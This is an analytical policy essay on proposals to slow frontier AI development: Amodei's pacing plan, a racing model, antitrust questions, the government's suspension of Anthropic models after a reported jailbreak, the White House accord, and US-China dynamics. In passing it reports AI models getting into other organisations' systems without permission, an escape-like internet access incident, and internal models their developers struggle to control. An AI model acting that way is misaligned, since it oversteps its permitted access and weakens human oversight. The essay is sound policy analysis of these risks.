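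This is a rough estimate of how long a careful approach would take, which is missing from the general argument about racing. Under Jones's model, a wait of that length could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by a few percentage points.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He did not mean a halt to training. His position is close to the "slow down" option in Quinnipiac's poll, which more people chose than the option to stop.

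### Three steps and a limit

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this on its own and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

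Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. According to ABC News, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

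Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If that lead were nine months, for example, all delays for safety would have to fit within it, and a single three-month round of tests would use up a third. Amodei feared that once the lead was gone, Chinese developers would take the risks that American companies had avoided, and that if they did so without disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily.

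The two ways to get more time under this limit are to lengthen the lead and to persuade China to slow down as well. On the day of the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the lead. Amodei thought that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison holds only if both sides accept the speed limit.

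Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any plausible American lead. If he is right, the plan depends on an agreement with China, which Amodei treated as its most distant part. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal, in which case companies in democratic countries might carry out much of the plan by themselves. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard alignment is.

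Bauschard raises a different problem, that nobody has defined the lead. One country can have the best model while the other has more factories, robots or engineers. He asks which capability matters, whether the other side could counter it, and how long the advantage would last. These questions matter because if nobody can measure the lead, nobody can tell how much delay it allows, and a company in a hurry can always claim that there is no time left for delay.

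### Who agreed and who did not

Sam Altman replied in a post the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic rents a great deal of data centre capacity from Musk. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Parekh also counts Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, among those who agreed.

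OpenAI had moved in this direction before the essay appeared. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a statement from a few days earlier in which Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported international work on when development "should slow or stop". Altman then said that AI would still progress rapidly, but more slowly than it could. He said safety cases and monitoring were worth their significant costs because "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

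Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, wrote that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. The White House also objected.

Commercial interests partly explain this. Nvidia sells chips, and a slower race would need fewer of them. A common limit on pace also tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, so it should appeal more to those in front than to those catching up. But Musk was trying to catch up and endorsed it anyway. He may have been worried about the risk, or he may have thought that agreeing did not commit him to anything as long as nobody had written the rule.

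The demand came from employees of AI companies as well as executives. The employees signed an open letter that called on governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but thought other points were less clear.

### Why a company that wants to slow down may still hurry

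Executives can sincerely want a slower race and still run it at full speed, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hurry. If there is a disaster, neither gets anything.

If both companies are careful, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. They are equally likely to win the race, so each has a 47.5 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. If both hurry, the chance of disaster rises to 20 per cent, and each company's chance of winning without one falls to 40 per cent. If only one hurries, the chance of disaster is still 20 per cent, but that company wins the race nine times in ten.

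| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | Each expects 47.5 | A expects 8, B expects 72 |
| A hurries | A expects 72, B expects 8 | Each expects 40 |

Whatever B does, A does better by hurrying. It gets 72 instead of 47.5 if B is careful, and 40 instead of 8 if B hurries. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both hurry and each gets 40, although each would have got 47.5 if both had been careful. Both developers would sign an agreement to be careful but would then be tempted to break it.

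A penalty for hurrying can change this. Hurrying gains A 24.5 against a careful rival and 32 against a hasty one, so only a penalty above 32 makes care the better choice whatever B does. Inspection can also work. Suppose both developers have promised to be careful, and either forfeits the whole prize if caught hurrying. Cheating becomes the worse choice once inspectors would catch it more than 34 per cent of the time. Evaluators therefore don't need to catch every violation, but somebody must be able to punish the ones they catch very severely.

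If hurrying carries more than about a 47 per cent risk of disaster, a developer does best to be careful when its rival is careful. At a 50 per cent risk, for instance, it would expect 45 from hurrying against a careful rival, but 47.5 from being careful too. If the rival hurries, however, the developer still does better to hurry, expecting 25 rather than 5.

Developers face the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described for governments, but being careful requires far more trust. In their example, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Here, with a 50 per cent risk, a developer should be careful only if it is at least eight-ninths sure that its rival will be careful too. Developers may therefore keep racing even if they all fear disaster.

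In the example, a disaster is worth zero, but someone who expects to die in it might count it as a heavy loss. At the original risks, the best response to a careful rival is to be careful too if the disaster counts as a loss of more than about 163, or 1.6 times the prize. Against a hasty rival, haste is still the better choice, because the danger is 20 per cent either way and a careful developer only gives up its chance of winning.

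Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their teams differ in ability, and each chooses how much of its ability to give up for safety. The team with the most ability left over wins, and its level of safety determines how likely a disaster is. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win, which is Amodei's limit in mathematical form. They found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

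That result is a problem for a plan based on inspection. Showing that a competitor is keeping its promises should reduce the pressure to race, but an inspection report could also lead a company to take more risks if it reveals that the competitor is only slightly ahead. Evaluators would do best to publish a great deal about safety and little about progress, but the two are hard to separate when the main safety concern is how quickly AI is improving.

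Amanda Askell and colleagues, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described cutting corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain from cooperating but each thinks it is better off not doing so. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause failed for this reason. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

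### Could they legally agree?

American companies that agreed to slow down might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh the benefits to competition of an agreement between competitors against the harms. But they condemn a few types of agreement outright, whatever the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Rivals who promise one another not to develop or release products for a while are, at least in form, limiting output.

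Safety might be a poor defence even if a court weighed the benefits. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court could be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

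The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which testers look for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met a set safety threshold. Felstead compares several ways to set up such a scheme.

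| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, on its own | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Moderate | One company's failed test still holds back the others' products |
| The companies, through a joint agreement | High | A court might condemn it outright |
| Congress, through a law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

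The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement. In the example with A and B, those features make care worthwhile. An arrangement loose enough to be clearly legal would leave companies almost as tempted to hurry as before.

Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of lawsuits could also discourage much milder cooperation, such as testing models jointly, sharing safety information or pooling resources. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, issue guidance on which safety agreements they would accept. He also wants a narrow exemption for AI companies, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion,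 but opposes a general one.

### The charge of a cartel

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI adviser until March, responded on 13 September to the companies' call for a slower pace. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to go ahead, since they were themselves the frontier. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, their simplest course was to agree not to build it. But he told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

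Sacks was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) treated the remark about a cartel as an accusation of this kind. People who wanted much more regulation than Sacks did were also suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, although it proposed a way to hold safety talks in the meantime. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

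The suspicion is reasonable. Companies that may legally agree on how fast to improve their products may find it easy to agree on other things, such as prices. An approval process that only large companies can afford would also keep small ones out. But Sacks's own advice does not work, because he told the companies to *agree* not to build superintelligence while opposing the waiver that would make such an agreement safe to sign. Each company could legally stop on its own, but it would then be in the position of the careful developer who expects 8.

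The companies' later statements answer part of the charge. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before dealing with safety, which he probably would not have said if the exemption had been the main aim. In November Amodei gave Sacks what he had asked for on liability, writing that regulation should add to existing liability and that a company should remain liable even if it complied with every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed, but added that liability, though vital, is not enough on its own.

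Sacks thought that product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. From 9 December, European Union rules will also extend strict liability to makers of standalone software by treating it as a product. Liability resembles the penalty in the example with A and B, but if the prize were worth $1.5 trillion, as much as Anthropic at its share offering, the penalty would have to exceed $480 billion, more than three times the money Anthropic had available in September. Courts also award damages only after the harm, and after the kind of catastrophe Amodei feared, there might be no company left to pay them.

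### Inspectors with a desk at the company

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote, but thought Amodei's worries came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf saw the plan as a set of proposals that all helped Anthropic and that the company could revise whenever they got in its way.

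Karpf was most critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argued that an evaluator with the same skills and data but a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for one. If people invested in Anthropic paid the evaluators a matching salary, the evaluators would not be independent. He thought the closest precedent was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

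Sacks had also questioned METR's independence. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". In any voluntary audit, the company can revoke the auditor's authority.

But Karpf was less fair when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. On the same day, Heck had called for a national law that would make developers test frontier models and give the government "the power to block" unsafe ones. A company that only wanted to avoid oversight would not normally ask for that, though it might if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its competitors, as Karpf suspected.

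The evaluators' first months offer some evidence for both sides. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them. In November METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, published an assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An auditor that Anthropic controlled would probably not have said so. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The public had to trust METR's judgement of data that only METR and Anthropic could see, and METR could only publish its findings.

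Some critics thought that the companies' sincerity mattered little. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the call for pacing might be sincere, but argued that it would also help the leading companies by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models had caused. A proposal that suits the companies is more likely to be adopted, but they may support it only while it suits them.

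Amodei replied that Anthropic competes in order to improve the industry, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". When candidates accepted a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He admitted that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

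### What the companies did

OpenAI had already slowed down twice before the essay. In August it said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz recalled. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It stopped more work on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trained frontier models without live internet access and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

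These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop important work on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI's sales still grew fast in the quarter that included most of them. But each pause lasted two weeks or less, followed a particular problem that engineers could try to fix, and didn't require OpenAI to trust a competitor. Amodei's slowdown of a year or two would last at least 25 times as long as a two-week pause, and nobody could say in advance what would end it.

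Releases continued through the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These releases were consistent with what Amodei and Altman had promised, since both had said that progress would continue. But neither had said how fast their models would have improved otherwise, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had slowed down.

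On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which they had struggled to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

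Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei published his second essay, which outlined principles for a federal law. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He also wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believed it could be built safely. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's research institute had said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

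Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the US resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Testing China's willingness this way risks some of the American lead, which Amodei wants to keep in case China refuses.

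Employees were debating whether their companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from criminals who might misuse a released model. But Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face break-in had happened during an internal test.

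## The White House accord and the argument from China

The companies that called for a slower pace in September 2026 wanted the government to restrain their rivals too. President Trump had already shown that he was reluctant to do that. He was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. He signed a milder version twelve days after rejecting the first.

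### The order of 2 June

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order gave the government a larger role than at any time since Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting rule.

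The role was still modest, since developers can decline to take part and the tests cover only cyber abilities. That part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. The 30 days also come shortly before release, when a company may already have been using the model for its own research for months.

In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies and settled the details of the scheme. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), they kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it. While the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever delayed a model.

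### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after signing the order, the administration went much further. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with some cybersecurity safeguards removed that only vetted organisations could use. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials.

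On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and on the company's own staff. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

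On 26 June the department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that stopped the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. OpenAI responded by limiting access to three of its GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials, though it did not want such reviews to become the norm.

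The government had taken a leading company's best models off the market within hours and obtained concessions in less than three weeks. The financial damage seems to have been small. The shutdown came at the end of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, although the company could still sell its older models during the shutdown.

This was crude supervision, however. Officials acted on a tip from another company about a model whose safeguards the government had already helped to test. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The letter did not tell Anthropic to stop training anything, though it would have hampered research by keeping foreign staff away from the models.

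### A doubtful legal power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The department often sends these letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreigners everywhere.

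The legal question is whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. A user of Fable sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the legal basis uncertain.

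The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had complained that Chinese developers did this. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can, with enough work, get from it back to the original code. Distillation looks similar to this kind of reverse engineering. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), however, found the authority plausible. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before a court could settle the matter.

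Even if the department would have won, export law is a poor tool for slowing superintelligence, because an American company exports nothing when its American staff use a model to build its successor.

### The accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump met the heads of the leading companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. "Super Intelligence" is the government's name for all AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Amodei, Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg signed for their companies, as did Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

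The accord's text is about a page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through its clauses. The deadlines come from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the White House's AI task force. The table combines the deadlines given in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) and CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

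| Clause | What each company promises | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use; keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January | What level of danger should stop the work |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December | The team's size and powers |
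| Outside auditor | Let an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | 31 December | How much the auditor may see or publish |
| Board oversight | Have a committee of independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Board reviews in January | Whether the committee can halt a project |
| Common standards | Meet regularly to update standards and best practices | None | What the standards will require |
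| Future laws | Accept that it "may make sense" to put these steps into law | None | When, and which steps |

The clause on internal controls is the most useful because it applies during training, when the June order requires no checks. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. Its promise about models that break into other systems responds to incidents over the summer. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by September Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident in testing.

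The auditing clause is weaker than it sounds. Auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a company with lax controls could pass. Minimum standards could close this gap, but the companies have until a month after hiring their auditors to adopt them.

The clause on board oversight gives directors the final say. But OpenAI's board had full legal power over the company in 2023 and still could not overrule its staff and investors, so a board committee may find it hard to stop a profitable project.

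### What the government can do under it

The accord is a voluntary audit, the loosest of the proposed arrangements. Its main difference from a supervised project is that officials cannot delay or stop a model. They also cannot inspect one. The reports go to the company's directors, and the accord does not entitle the task force to see them. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and one of its chairs is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

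Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", according to Basu. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That month, most Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but he had settled on a policy that required very little of the companies.

Defenders of the accord can point to its speed. Congress spent two years on recombinant DNA without passing a law, whereas Trump got six competitors to sign within three weeks of Amodei's essay. Zuckerberg and Huang signed even though both had opposed a coordinated slowdown. Amodei called the accord "a start", and it could prepare the way for a law, because the auditors will gain experience and the companies will struggle to argue that something they promised in writing is impossible.

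The accord can be criticized for letting the companies supervise themselves. The objections to Anthropic's embedded evaluators also apply here, since each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Huang and Zuckerberg may have signed because the accord would not slow anyone down. The accord could also make a law less likely if politicians treat it as proof that they have dealt with the problem, as Sacks seemed to.

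Both sides have a point, but the critics' is stronger for anyone who wants superintelligence built slowly. The accord may well prevent some accidents like the Hugging Face one, but if an auditor found that a company could not control its newest model, the company could carry on anyway.

### Measuring the American lead

The administration has gone no further because it believes that any rule that slows American companies helps Chinese ones to overtake them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) records that the administration called its July 2025 strategy "Winning the Race". The further ahead American companies are, the longer they could be delayed without danger.

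Researchers usually estimate America's lead over China in AI from test scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lead had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index, notes when an American model first reached each level, and counts the months until a Chinese model matched it.

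This method can understate or overstate the American lead. It compares only models that outsiders can test, and Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have far stronger ones that they have not released. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. But if Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies have penetrated every leading American company, the lead could disappear suddenly.

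The lead also varies by capability. Nextgov reported that by the end of June, Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the leading American models. The June order and the letter to Anthropic both concerned cyber capabilities. A cybersecurity executive complained that the controls on Fable restricted only the organisations that needed it for defence.

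Another approach is to count computers, which is a better guide to the next few years than to today. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the surveyed computing performance and China had 15 per cent. The survey covered perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity at most, and it will underestimate any country that hides its clusters.

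In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which were powerful though not its newest, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. An administration that put the lead over China above everything else would presumably have kept such chips out of the country. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. But the sales also give Chinese developers more computing power, so they probably reduce the same American lead that safety rules are said to endanger.

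### What China controls and what it wants

Chinese developers face more binding rules than American ones, although the argument from China also assumes that they would race ahead unchecked. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the government's interim measures. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Its models must also respect "core socialist values". Much of this is censorship, which does nothing to keep a powerful model under control. Like the American rules, the measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese company could automate its own research without registering anything.

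But the Chinese government hardly needs a special law to stop a company. In November 2020 it halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology firm, two days before trading was due to start. The offering would have been the largest in history at the time. If Chinese leaders decided that superintelligence threatened their rule, they could impose a pause at home far more easily than an American president could.

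China's government currently wants to spread AI quickly through factories, hospitals and offices. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70 per cent of the relevant economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not name superintelligence as a goal, though the computing power and engineers it pays for would be useful in building it.

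China officially supports international control of AI. In October 2023 it proposed that AI always remain under human control and that the United Nations have a central role in governing it. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. By contrast, at a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation presented the "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

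China's offers may be partly propaganda, as some historians think the Baruch Plan was. They would constrain China little, since none of them would limit how powerful a model may be. The 2023 proposal also includes an objection to countries that obstruct others' AI development, which is plainly aimed at American chip controls. But Washington cannot know what China would accept in private without asking, and no such negotiation has taken place, so the claim that China would never slow down is a guess.

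### The hotline and what inspectors would need to see

The American and Chinese governments took a small step in September 2026, when they agreed at a state visit to set up a hotline for AI incidents. If American AI agents escaped from a test and began hacking Chinese banks, officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was an accident or an attack, and a phone call might prevent retaliation.

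A hotline does not limit anyone's research, and each side has to take the other's word for what happened, but it can lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. They could agree on that treaty partly because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, which nobody can do with an AI training run.

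For a joint slowdown, each government would need answers to several harder questions:

- **Where are the chips?** Large data centres show up on satellite images and use a great deal of electricity. Smuggled chips spread over many small sites are much harder to find.
- **What are they doing?** Training used to stand out from serving customers because it needs thousands of chips in constant, fast communication. Reinforcement learning has blurred the difference, since the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.
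- **What are the researchers doing?** A better algorithm can achieve the same result with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing loosens over time. Inspectors would need some view of research inside the companies, particularly research that AI does.
- **Has anyone copied a model?** A country that secretly holds its rival's best model could obey every limit on training and still be level.

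American officials would look for a secret Chinese state laboratory, possibly a military one, while Chinese officials would want to know about the unreleased models of several private American companies. Both would fear that inspectors might steal what they came to check, as Soviet leaders feared that atomic inspectors would show the Americans where to bomb.

Inspection does not have to be perfect, however. Suppose both countries agree to halve their pace, and China secretly returns to full speed. Each month of cheating gains it half a month. If American inspectors took six months to notice, China would have gained three months, and a seven-month American lead would have shrunk to four. The United States could therefore tolerate fairly slow detection. China starts behind and could not tolerate the same delay, because six months of American cheating would leave it ten months behind instead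 of seven. On these numbers, China takes the greater risk by signing, although Americans usually worry that China would be the one to break its word.

### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei would get around the objection by slowing down only as far as the American lead allows. The total delay allowed is the same whether it comes as one long pause or as years at a slightly lower speed. With a lead of seven months, American companies could stop for seven months or run at half speed for fourteen. Either way, they would end up seven months behind where they would have been, and China would have caught up.

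That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American companies slowed down. But Chinese developers progress partly by distilling American models and copying methods that have been shown to work, so they would have less to copy. Suppose a share *k* of China's speed depends on America's. With a lead of *L* months, American companies could then fall *L*/(1 − *k*) months behind their original schedule before China drew level.

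| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Total delay a seven-month lead allows |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| A quarter | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months |

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". By this formula, a seven-month lead would provide that only if about 40% to 70% of Chinese progress depended on American progress. That is possible, but nobody has measured it well. The formula gives the delay that would use up the whole lead, which no American government would plan to do, so the practical delay would be shorter.

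A slowdown within the lead therefore answers the objection for months, perhaps a year. That is enough time to test a new model thoroughly or fix a fault like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. If making superintelligence safe takes many years, as Lifland thinks, China would have to slow down as well.

The argument from China is also weaker against some kinds of supervision than others, because it is an argument against long delays. A power to stop a dangerous model causes no delay until someone uses it, and the administration was willing to take Anthropic's best models away from customers for 18 days in June. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Amodei said at the signing of the accord that the companies could "win safely" by working with the president. The government could have asked for the power to stop them without giving up on winning.

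Without clear authority to halt American training runs, the US government would struggle to negotiate a joint limit with China, because Chinese leaders would want to know whether it could make its own companies comply. The accord does not give a president that authority, export law probably doesn't either, and nobody has tested whether the Defense Production Act does. Until a president clearly has it, he cannot offer an American pause in exchange for a Chinese one.

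## Congress in 2026: licensing, a ban, or public ownership

Congress could give the president clear authority to halt a training run, and in 2026 it had several proposals before it. Some would make developers submit their models to outside tests, one would ban superintelligence, and another would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. None had become law by the end of November.

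### What the states already require

California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported both state laws and a similar one in Illinois.

To comply with California's law, Anthropic writes and publishes its own plan for assessing threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and for protecting its models from theft. California can fine the company for breaking the plan, but cannot keep a model off the market on the grounds that the plan is too weak.

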